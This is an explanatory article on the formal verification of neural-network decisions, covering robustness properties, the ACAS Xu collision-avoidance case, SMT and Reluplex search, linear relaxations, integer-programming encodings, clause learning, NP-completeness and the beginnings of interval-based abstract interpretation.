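# Formal verification of single neural-network decisions, and of the systems that contain them

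## What it means to verify one decision of a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Engineers want such proofs where a wrong output could injure someone, as in aircraft, self-driving cars or medical diagnosis. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea of proving a program correct to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number.

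Turing could check his factorial program against a mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody has such a definition for a picture of a cat. That is why people train networks to recognise cats instead of writing programs to do it, and it also means that nobody can prove a network recognises cats correctly. As Albarghouthi puts it, we can still write down particular things that the network should or should not do, and prove those. The smallest unit for such a proof is a single decision, which is one call of the network, from one input to one output.

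### The network as a function

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers and passes it through a sequence of layers, without loops. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds fixed constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to each result. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write a layer as

ReLU(W·v + b)

where v is the list of numbers from the layer before, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, z). It leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by 0. Training chooses the weights. Once training is over they no longer change, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function f from n real numbers to m real numbers.

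ReLU has one straight piece for negative z and another for positive z. If we fix which piece applies for every ReLU in the network, the only remaining operations are multiplying by constants and adding, so the network is linear (plus a constant) on the inputs with that pattern. The function f is made up of these flat pieces. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs, though many patterns never occur for any real input.

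Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. Its hidden layer has two nodes, and its output y adds up what they produce:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

For the input (0.5, −1), z1 is −0.5 and z2 is 1.5. The first ReLU returns 0, the second returns 1.5, and y is 1.5. For the input (1, 1), z1 is 2, z2 is 0, and y is 2.

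A network that chooses among options usually outputs one score per option, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a decision. In image classifiers, the decision is the class with the highest score.

### Properties and counterexamples

A property consists of a condition on the inputs (the precondition) and a condition that the outputs must then satisfy (the postcondition). Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, treat both conditions as sets: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) must lie in a set Y. For the small network above, take this property:

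If x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1], then y is at most 2.5.

The property is true because the largest value of y on this square is 2. A method can prove the property as long as it overestimates this maximum by less than 0.5. A method that could show only that y stays below 5 would give a correct bound, but one too loose to prove the property.

A counterexample is an input that meets the input condition but whose output breaks the output condition. The property above has none. If the limit were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the input (1, 1) would be a counterexample, because its output is 2.

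In practice, verifiers usually search for a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) restates the claim that every x in X has an acceptable output as the question of whether some x in X has an unacceptable one. If no such x exists, the tool reports UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the property holds. If one exists, the tool reports SAT, and that x is the counterexample.

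The same convention governs VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools that began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as a network, a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit. The file that holds the two conditions describes what would count as a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no check that quick for the answer UNSAT. So when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it.

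### Local robustness

The property that researchers study most is that small changes to an input leave the decision alone. Interest in it comes from adversarial inputs, which are inputs that the network classifies correctly until somebody alters them slightly. Katz and colleagues define a network as δ-locally-robust at an input x₀ if it assigns the same label to x₀ and to every x with

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ.

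The expression on the left is the max norm of the difference, which is the largest change in any one coordinate. So all coordinates may change at once, each independently by up to δ. Mathematicians call the resulting set a ball, but it is shaped like a box (a square in two dimensions, a cube in three). Liu and colleagues say the max norm is a common choice because simple linear inequalities describe this box. The output condition, that the desired class c must score higher than every other class, is also linear.

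An image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so the box around it has 784 dimensions. With δ = 0.1, the box contains every copy of the digit that is brighter or darker by up to 0.1, and every speckled version in which each pixel shifts by its own amount within that limit. A drop of ink in the corner falls outside the box because it changes a few pixels by far more than 0.1. A slight rotation usually falls outside too. A proof of robustness in the max norm covers neither, and Albarghouthi remarks that the list of changes one might want covered (contrast, white balance, photo filters) has no natural end. Someone therefore has to choose which changes a proof should cover.

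The definition requires only that the label stay the same, so a network can be robust at x₀ even if its label there is wrong. For example, a network that classifies an image of a 7 as a 1 is robust at that image if it also classifies all the neighbouring images as a 1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* instead requires the correct class throughout the ball, so someone must know the correct class of x₀.

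A local guarantee covers only the inputs near one chosen input. Katz and colleagues also describe a global version, which requires that any two inputs within δ of each other produce corresponding outputs that differ by at most ε. To check this, they put two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer restricted to a small box. They managed to prove the global version only for small networks.

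### A rule for avoiding collisions

One can state a robustness property for any classifier and any input with almost no knowledge of the task. It takes an expert to write properties that encode what a system is for, and the standard source of examples of such properties is ACAS Xu.

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems under development to improve on the one that large commercial aircraft carry today. It advises an aircraft, the "ownship", on how to turn when another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained an array of 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues studied an early prototype of these networks.

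Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance between the aircraft, the angle at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers picked nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score determines the advisory.

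Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties for them. The one they label φ1 reads:

- Input condition: the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres), the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 60 feet per second or less.
- Output condition: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500.

Informally, φ1 means that a slow, distant intruder is no cause for alarm. The rule doesn't restrict the two angles, so it must hold for an intruder in any direction and on any heading. A score of at most 1500 need not be the lowest of the five, so the network could satisfy φ1 and still advise a turn. Other properties specify the advisory itself. For example, φ5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score if an intruder is near and approaches from the left.

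The verifier found counterexamples to two of the ten properties. Property φ8 allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after a previous "weak left" when vertical separation is large, and the verifier found an input on which the network departed from the lookup table. There were already signs of this discrepancy in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. Property φ2 forbids "clear of conflict" from ever being the worst-scoring option for a slow and distant intruder, and 35 of the 36 networks violated it. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory and the property had not allowed for that. A counterexample establishes that the network and the property disagree, but someone must still decide which of them to fix. Albarghouthi is among those who think that finding the right properties is harder than verifying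 them, and the φ2 result supports that view.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of these networks, using five arbitrary inputs and five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. The advisory was stable for every δ at three of the inputs, but at the other two it was stable for 0.025 and not for 0.05. A single threshold for the whole network would therefore make little sense, and they expect that users will have to set one for each input. ACAS Xu was still among the VNN-COMP benchmarks in 2025.

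### What testing leaves open

Before anyone verified these networks, certifying a collision-avoidance system usually included simulation, in one case of 1.5 million encounters. Katz and colleagues call this insufficient for proving that a network has no faulty behaviour, and simulating more encounters would not make it sufficient.

A test settles the matter for one input. Suppose a network with a single input x has passed any finite number of tests. Pick a point a that was not among them, and a width w smaller than the distance from a to the nearest test. Three additional ReLUs can compute

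ReLU(x − a + w) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w).

This expression is 0 everywhere except within w of a, where it rises to a peak of height w. For any limit, adding a large enough multiple of the expression to the output gives a new network that matches the old one on every test but exceeds the limit at a. So no finite set of passed tests can by itself establish an upper bound on the output. Nobody would build such a spike on purpose, but adversarial inputs are evidence that trained networks do misbehave in places where the data showed no problem.

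A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but there are still far too many to check one by one. Five inputs of 32 bits each allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, around 10⁴⁸, and an image has far more than five pixels. Checking a coarser grid is feasible but leaves gaps, unless something else is known about how the network behaves between the grid points. Katz and colleagues raise this point against an early verification method by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, which replaces the neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points. A verdict of "robust" then depends on the assumption that the points represent the neighbourhood correctly.

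Testing can still refute a property with little computation, since one failed test is a counterexample. Some verifiers therefore test first. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, simulated a fixed number of inputs for each VNN-COMP problem and attempted a proof only if none of them violated the property.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds.

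A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, so the value of a sound verifier depends on how often it gives a definite answer. Many tools deliberately give up completeness. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others, which is much quicker than computing the exact set. If every output in this set satisfies the output condition, so does every output of the network. If some do not, the network may never produce those outputs, so the tool should answer "unknown".

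A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, but in practice it may not finish. Reluplex, the complete verifier of Katz and colleagues, timed out on φ7, and on φ1 for 4 of the 45 networks.

Authors define "sound" and "complete" somewhat differently. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if the property is true whenever the method answers "holds", and they treat the requirement that reported violations be real as part of completeness. Katz and colleagues, following mathematical logic, call a method sound only if both of its answers are correct. The difference hardly matters for a tool that returns a counterexample, because running the network once on that counterexample shows whether the violation is real.

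### Three families of methods

Gros, Hermanns, Hoffmann, Klauck and Steinmetz, who study networks that steer systems in random environments, sort the existing methods into three families.

- **SAT-modulo-theories** (SMT) methods turn the network and the negated property into a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and search for a solution. The works they cite are Ehlers (2017), *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*; Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2017), *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*; and Katz and colleagues.
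- **Abstract interpretation** pushes a whole set of inputs through the network at once, in the form of a simpler set that encloses it. Here they cite Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), *AI2*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*.
- **Quantitative analysis** asks for a number, such as the distance to the nearest error, where the other two ask for a yes or no. They cite Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), *Provable Robustness of ReLU Networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, and Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*.

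(Anyone who looks up the reference to Gehr will arrive at a paper about Storm, a model checker. Entries 21 and 25 of the printed bibliography appear to be swapped.)

Other authors group the methods differently. Albarghouthi has two groups, constraint-based and abstraction-based, which match the SMT and abstract-interpretation families fairly well, but neither covers quantitative analysis. Liu and colleagues classify methods by their use of reachability, optimisation and search, and treat Reluplex as a combination of search and optimisation. The families are better for classifying ideas than software, since current tools mix them. PyRAT, which came third at VNN-COMP in 2025, is based on abstract interpretation, but its developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks because it also splits hard problems into cases. A method can also belong to one of the families without producing proofs.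 The work by Wicker and colleagues, for example, is a testing method, as its title states.

Gros and his co-authors observe that the families all concern the behaviour of "a single input/output function call". When a network acts repeatedly, and its earlier actions help create the situations it faces later, there is the further question of where the whole sequence of decisions leads.

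## Searching for a counterexample with SMT and integer programming

A verifier searching for a counterexample has to choose whether each ReLU is active (z is at least 0 and passes through unchanged) or inactive (z is at most 0 and the output is 0). After making these choices, it has to determine whether any input satisfies the resulting linear equations and inequalities. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) uses a separate program for each task, one well suited to it.

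A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. It sets one variable, works out which other values follow, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. For a network, each variable records whether a particular ReLU is active. A theory solver handles the arithmetic by checking whether any real numbers fit the SAT solver's choices so far. If none do, the SAT solver must change at least one choice. This architecture is usually called DPLL(T), after a classic SAT algorithm and the theory T, which here is linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

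### One formula for the network and the negated property

Take the small network from the previous section and the property that y is at most 2.5. If a1 and a2 stand for the outputs of the two ReLUs, the solver receives these conditions, all of which must hold together:

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 (the input condition)
- z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and y = a1 + a2 (the weights)
- a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)
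- y > 2.5 (the negation of the output condition)

Every solution is a counterexample, so the answer "unsatisfiable" proves the property.

Once we choose a case for each ReLU, everything is linear, and finding the largest possible y is a linear program, meaning the maximisation of a linear expression under linear constraints. The network has four patterns of signs, so there are four linear programs:

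| z1 | z2 | y equals | Largest y | Reached, for example, at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

No pattern allows y to exceed 2, so the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the property. If the limit were 1.5, the solver could stop after the first row.

A general-purpose SMT solver can do all this if each ReLU is written as an if-then-else: a equals z if z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise. But the number of patterns doubles with every ReLU. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), SMT solvers could handle only networks of fewer than ten neurons until shortly before then.

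### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues wanted to avoid splitting into cases for as many ReLUs as possible. They started from simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. It can change some variables freely and computes the others from them using the equations, so the equations always hold, but a variable may lie outside its bounds. When one does, simplex moves a free variable to bring it back, first swapping the roles of two variables (a "pivot") if necessary. If no free variable can move in a direction that helps, the constraints have no solution.

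Reluplex adds ReLUs to this procedure. It represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, its input z and its output a, and it lets them disagree for a while. The search then goes as follows:

1. If a variable is out of bounds, correct it with simplex steps.
2. If all variables are within bounds but some pair breaks a = ReLU(z), change z to suit a, or a to suit z. This may push another variable out of bounds, which leads back to step 1.
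3. If the same pair has needed attention five times, split the problem into one case with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. (Katz and colleagues found the number five by experiment.)
4. Answer SAT as soon as all bounds and all pairs are in order. Answer UNSAT when every case has ended in a contradiction.

Suppose we ask whether the small network can produce an output of 1.5 or more. All values start at 0, and one possible run looks like this:

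| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | y | Next problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y by raising a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | a1 is not ReLU(z1) |
| Raise z1 by raising x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1, raise x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | a2 is not ReLU(z2) |
| Lower z2, keep z1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | none |

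The input (0.75, 0.75) produces 1.5, and the search found it without splitting on either ReLU. If we ask for 2.5 instead, there is no solution, so no repair can succeed and Reluplex has to split. In the case z1 ≤ 0, a1 is 0 and y equals a2, which can't exceed 2, so Reluplex can rule out this case without deciding the sign of z2.

Reluplex also tightens the bounds of its variables during the search. If the bounds imply that some z must be positive, its ReLU is active and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest. When bounds contradict each other, Reluplex can also trace the contradiction to the split that caused it. If there are eight nested splits and the contradiction comes from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

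### The ACAS Xu experiment

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple questions about two of the 45 collision-avoidance networks. Each question was whether one output could reach a certain value, and all eight had solutions. With a limit of four hours per question, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, solved three in about a second each. Reluplex solved all eight, seven in under ten seconds each and the other in 93 seconds.

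The comparison is somewhat uneven because the SMT solvers calculated with exact fractions, while Reluplex used faster floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues give this and the SMT solvers' lack of built-in support for ReLUs as reasons for those solvers' poor results. They also acknowledge that floating-point arithmetic leaves Reluplex without a strict guarantee of soundness.

Then came the ten properties.

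| Property | Situation | Result | Time for solved networks | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | slow, distant intruder | proven for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| φ2 | slow, distant intruder | counterexample for 35, proven for 1 | 23 hours | 372,903 |
| φ3 | intruder straight ahead, approaching | proven for 42 | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| φ4 | intruder straight ahead, slower, moving away | proven for 42 | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
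| φ5 | near intruder from the left | proven for 1 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| φ6 | intruder far enough away | proven for 1 | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| φ7 | large vertical separation | timeout for 1 | – | – |
| φ8 | large vertical separation after "weak left" | counterexample for 1 | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| φ9 | nearby intruder after "weak right" | proven for 1 | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| φ10 | far-away intruder | proven for 1 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

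The proofs of φ1 took about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns that 300 ReLUs could allow. The deepest chain of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested, never exceeded 69.

The size of the input set mattered at least as much as the size of the network, because more ReLUs can be either active or inactive over a larger set. Property φ3 covers only intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead, and each proof took about 11 minutes. Property φ6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet, and a single proof took more than two days. In the robustness tests, which used one network, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at one of the five chosen inputs for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

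These times are from a proof-of-concept program in 2017. They mattered because the networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had handled.

### A linear approximation of the whole network

In the same year, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, approached the problem from the other side. Reluplex starts out knowing almost nothing about how z and a are related. Ehlers's tool, Planet, first adds linear constraints that every ReLU obeys whichever piece applies. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

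a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities enclose a triangle in the (z, a) plane with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle contains every point the ReLU can produce and some it cannot, so it is a relaxation. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the original problem has none either.

In the small network z1 and z2 both lie between −2 and 2, and the last inequality becomes a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the inequalities for the two neurons gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3 and so does not prove that y stays below 2.5. But Ehlers adds the negated property, y ≥ 2.5, to the constraints and computes the bounds again. An output of 2.5 requires x1 to be at least 0.5, so neither z1 nor z2 can be below −0.5. With l = −0.5 the triangles shrink, the last inequality becomes a ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4, and y is at most 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the property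 is proved without any splits.

On larger networks the relaxation alone is seldom enough, so a SAT solver chooses phases (active or inactive). Before each new choice, a linear-programming solver checks the relaxed problem with the phases chosen so far. If the relaxed problem has no solution, no completion of these choices has one either. Planet also passes bounds through the network to find phases that follow from the ones already chosen, which takes much less computation than solving a linear program. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) rates Planet's relaxation as tighter than Reluplex's, but notes that Planet has no heuristic for deciding which ReLU to split on next.

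Ehlers tried Planet on an MNIST network with 1,341 nodes and 95% accuracy. He took an image of a 3 and asked whether noise could turn it into a 4, leaving the pixels near the border unchanged. For noise of up to 8% per pixel, Planet proved in under two minutes that this was impossible. For 12%, it ran out of time after four hours. He then allowed pixels to change by large amounts, as long as the noise differed by at most 5% between neighbouring pixels, like a stain on scanned paper. Planet proved in nine minutes that this kind of noise could not turn the 3 into a 4 either. A box cannot express this limit because it ties each pixel to its neighbours, but an SMT-style formula can, since it can contain any linear inequality between inputs, or between inputs and outputs.

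He also ran 500 questions about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical until he gave them Planet's extra inequalities. With these, Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was a little faster in most cases. So a good part of the speed came from the approximation rather than the search procedure around it.

### Mixed-integer programming

Gurobi does not use a SAT solver. It solves mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. One such variable per ReLU, b, can record the phase. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe an encoding that amounts to the following:

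- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ M⁺·b
- a ≤ z + M⁻·(1 − b)
- b is 0 or 1

M⁺ and M⁻ are positive constants large enough that z always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If b is 1, the third line gives a ≤ z, so a equals z and the ReLU is active. If b is 0, the second line gives a ≤ 0, so a is 0 and the ReLU is inactive. In each case, the bounds on z ensure that the other of these two lines has no effect.

Constants that are too small make the answer wrong. With M⁺ = 0.5 in the small network, neither ReLU could output more than 0.5, and the solver would wrongly report that y never exceeds 1.

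Constants that are too large slow the solver down. The solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting linear program, then splits on b only if that does not settle the question. With b free, the inequalities allow exactly Ehlers's triangle, with −M⁻ in place of l and M⁺ in place of u. The first linear program gives y ≤ 3 when both constants are 2, but when both are 1,000 it gives y ≤ 1,001, which is too loose to be useful.

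In their Gurobi encoding, Katz and colleagues had specified only that M was very large. According to their logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could avoid splitting and timed out whenever it could not. This fits this arithmetic and also Ehlers's finding that Gurobi succeeded with the extra inequalities. Good values for M come from computing bounds on every neuron, which the next section covers. Sälzer and Lange add that such bounds are guaranteed to exist only if the input condition limits every input, as it does for pixels.

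### Searching layer by layer

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) checked image classifiers near a given image, replacing the neighbourhood with a set of discrete points to make the search finite. Their method can start at the input or at a hidden layer. It takes a region around the values that the image produces at that layer, and a set of small manipulations of these values, and tries all the combinations. If none changes the class, the method refines the analysis by moving to the next layer. It uses the SMT solver Z3 to ensure that robustness at a deeper layer implies robustness at the shallower one.

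*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the method is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, and that it works on VGG16, an image classifier far larger than the ACAS Xu networks. The guarantee covers only the finite set of points, not the inputs between them. Ehlers notes that the method can check only robustness, not general properties. It reached larger networks than Reluplex by checking a narrower range of properties and giving a weaker guarantee.

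### Learning from contradictions

A SAT solver that only backtracked would run into the same contradiction repeatedly. Modern solvers avoid this with conflict-driven clause learning. They record the cause of each contradiction as a new condition, called a conflict clause, and never repeat the combination of choices that led to it.

Suppose the solver is looking for y > 2.5 in the small network and has chosen z1 active and z2 inactive. Then a2 is 0, so y equals a1, which is at most 2, contradicting y > 2.5. This contradiction does not depend on the phase of z1, so the solver can record the clause "z2 is active" instead of the longer "z1 is inactive or z2 is active". The shorter clause also rules out the pattern in which both ReLUs are inactive, before the solver has examined it. In a network with n ReLUs, a clause that names k phases excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ patterns, so it is worth some effort to find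 short clauses.

Planet finds short clauses by elastic filtering. It allows each phase constraint to be violated and uses a linear-programming solver to minimize the total violation. It then makes the most violated constraint strict and repeats this until the strict constraints alone have no solution. Those constraints form the clause. In the MNIST test that timed out at 12% noise, the clauses stayed long, which Ehlers took as a sign that the problem was hard.

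Reluplex analysed contradictions mainly to see how many splits it could undo. Its successor, Marabou, still lacked clause learning in its 2020 version, as Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out. Several groups have since brought the technique in:

- NeuralSAT, the tool of Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, combines clause learning with restarts, in which the solver drops its current choices but keeps its clauses. Its theory solver works with abstraction, the subject of the next section.
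- Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCDCL*, learn and manage clauses asynchronously to save time, and report a significant speed-up in most of their ACAS Xu and MNIST tests.
- *PICID* (2025) makes use of the proof that Marabou can write down when it finds a subproblem unsatisfiable. It traces the proof back to the phase choices that the argument needed and turns only these into a clause. Every clause then comes with a proof of its own.

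A solver can also reuse clauses from one question in later ones. This helps when an engineer tests how far a decision is robust by asking about a series of boxes around the same input. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a clause stays valid whenever the new question allows no additional inputs and no additional unwanted outputs. In the small network, "z2 is active" remains correct if we shrink the square of inputs or ask for y > 3. It is no longer correct if we ask for y > 1.5, because the input (0.9, 1) has z2 = −0.1 and an output of 1.9.

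Elsaleh and colleagues added this reuse to Marabou and tried it on three tasks: finding the robustness radius, splitting an input region into parts, and finding a minimal set of input features that is enough to determine the decision. The largest speed-up was a factor of 1.9. This helps when there are many queries to solve, but in the worst case a single additional ReLU doubles the number of patterns, which cancels the speed-up.

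Retraining or repairing a network is a harder case, because nearly every weight may change slightly and the old clauses may no longer hold. Yang and colleagues' tool, DeepInc, keeps the outline of the old search and checks, for each branch that ended in a contradiction, whether the same equation still yields one under the new weights. When the property held both before and after the change, DeepInc could be several orders of magnitude faster than starting afresh. It was less efficient in some cases, and in all of these Yang and colleagues saw evidence that a small change to the weights had essentially changed the network's behaviour.

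### Why the problem is hard, and for which networks

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows at most like a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Nobody knows a quick algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

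To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that a counterexample with a reasonably short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of every ReLU. This leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, and the missing bound on the number of digits follows from known facts about linear programs.

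The other half of the proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies at least one entry in every clause. Let each network input be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

computes "p or q or r": it is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output y adds up the results for all the clauses. With m clauses, y can reach m only if every clause is true, so finding an input with y = m solves the puzzle.

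There is one obstacle. Inputs are real numbers, and if every input is ½, the three entries of any clause add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as true, even in a formula that nobody can satisfy. Katz and colleagues tried to force the inputs close to 0 or 1 by requiring

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and ε, for a very small ε. But at x = ½ this expression is 0, so the requirement excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange replace it with

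ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0,

which holds only if x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. They go on to show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three different values. Simplifying the architecture is therefore not a way out.

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, the result implies that every complete verifier will be impractically slow on some networks, but it doesn't identify which ones. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and a network trained to steer an aircraft may be much easier to verify, as the ACAS Xu proofs suggest. The result also doesn't apply to a verifier that is allowed to answer "unknown".

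Sälzer and Lange also conclude from their argument that the problem can be solved quickly if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. In practice, only the unstable ReLUs count, those whose input can be negative or positive within the input set. With k unstable ReLUs, the search may have to solve up to 2ᵏ linear programs, but it gives a definite answer (up to rounding errors), finds an actual input that violates the property when the property fails, and can check any property that linear inequalities can express.

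In the small network, both ReLUs are unstable on the full square. If we restrict x1 to between 0.5 and 1 and x2 to between −0.5 and 0.5, neither z1 nor z2 can be negative, and one linear program is enough. To use this, a verifier must find the range of each z, and in a deep network finding that range exactly can be as hard as the original problem.

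## Bounding the outputs with abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation computes a range for each neuron and output that contains every value it can take. These ranges can be somewhat wider than the exact ones, but they take far less computation and are often enough to tell whether a ReLU's input can change sign. Sometimes the output ranges alone prove the property. Albarghouthi traces the framework to a 1977 paper by Cousot and Cousot, who developed it for analysing ordinary programs.

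The method replaces the set of inputs with a shape that a computer can store in a few numbers, such as a box. It then passes the shape through the network one layer at a time. Each kind of layer has a rule, called an abstract transformer, that turns the current shape into a new one containing everything the layer can produce from the points in the old shape. The family of shapes a method uses (all boxes, for example) is its abstract domain.

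### Why a success is a proof and a failure is not

Every rule keeps all the points that its layer can reach, so the last shape contains every output of the network and a successful check is a proof. A failed check is inconclusive. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a layer that computes 2·x1 − x2. The results are −1, 1, −1 and 2, which all satisfy the condition that the output be at least −2. But the smallest box around the four inputs also contains the point (0, 3), for which the layer returns −3, so the check fails. For the same network and condition, a tighter, slanted shape called a zonotope gives a lower bound of exactly −2, and the check succeeds.

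Some looseness can enter before the first layer. A box describes the max-norm neighbourhood of an image exactly, but a neighbourhood defined by straight-line distance is round, so even the smallest box around it has corners outside it. For text, Albarghouthi describes a property that allows each word to be replaced by a synonym. If each word is represented by a number, the interval from the smallest to the largest number among a word's synonyms also includes any unrelated words whose numbers fall in between.

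### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For an affine layer, which computes z = w1·v1 + … + wn·vn + b, each term contributes its own smallest and largest value:

- lower bound of z = b + the sum of min(wi·li, wi·ui)
- upper bound of z = b + the sum of max(wi·li, wi·ui)

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its rule is just [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

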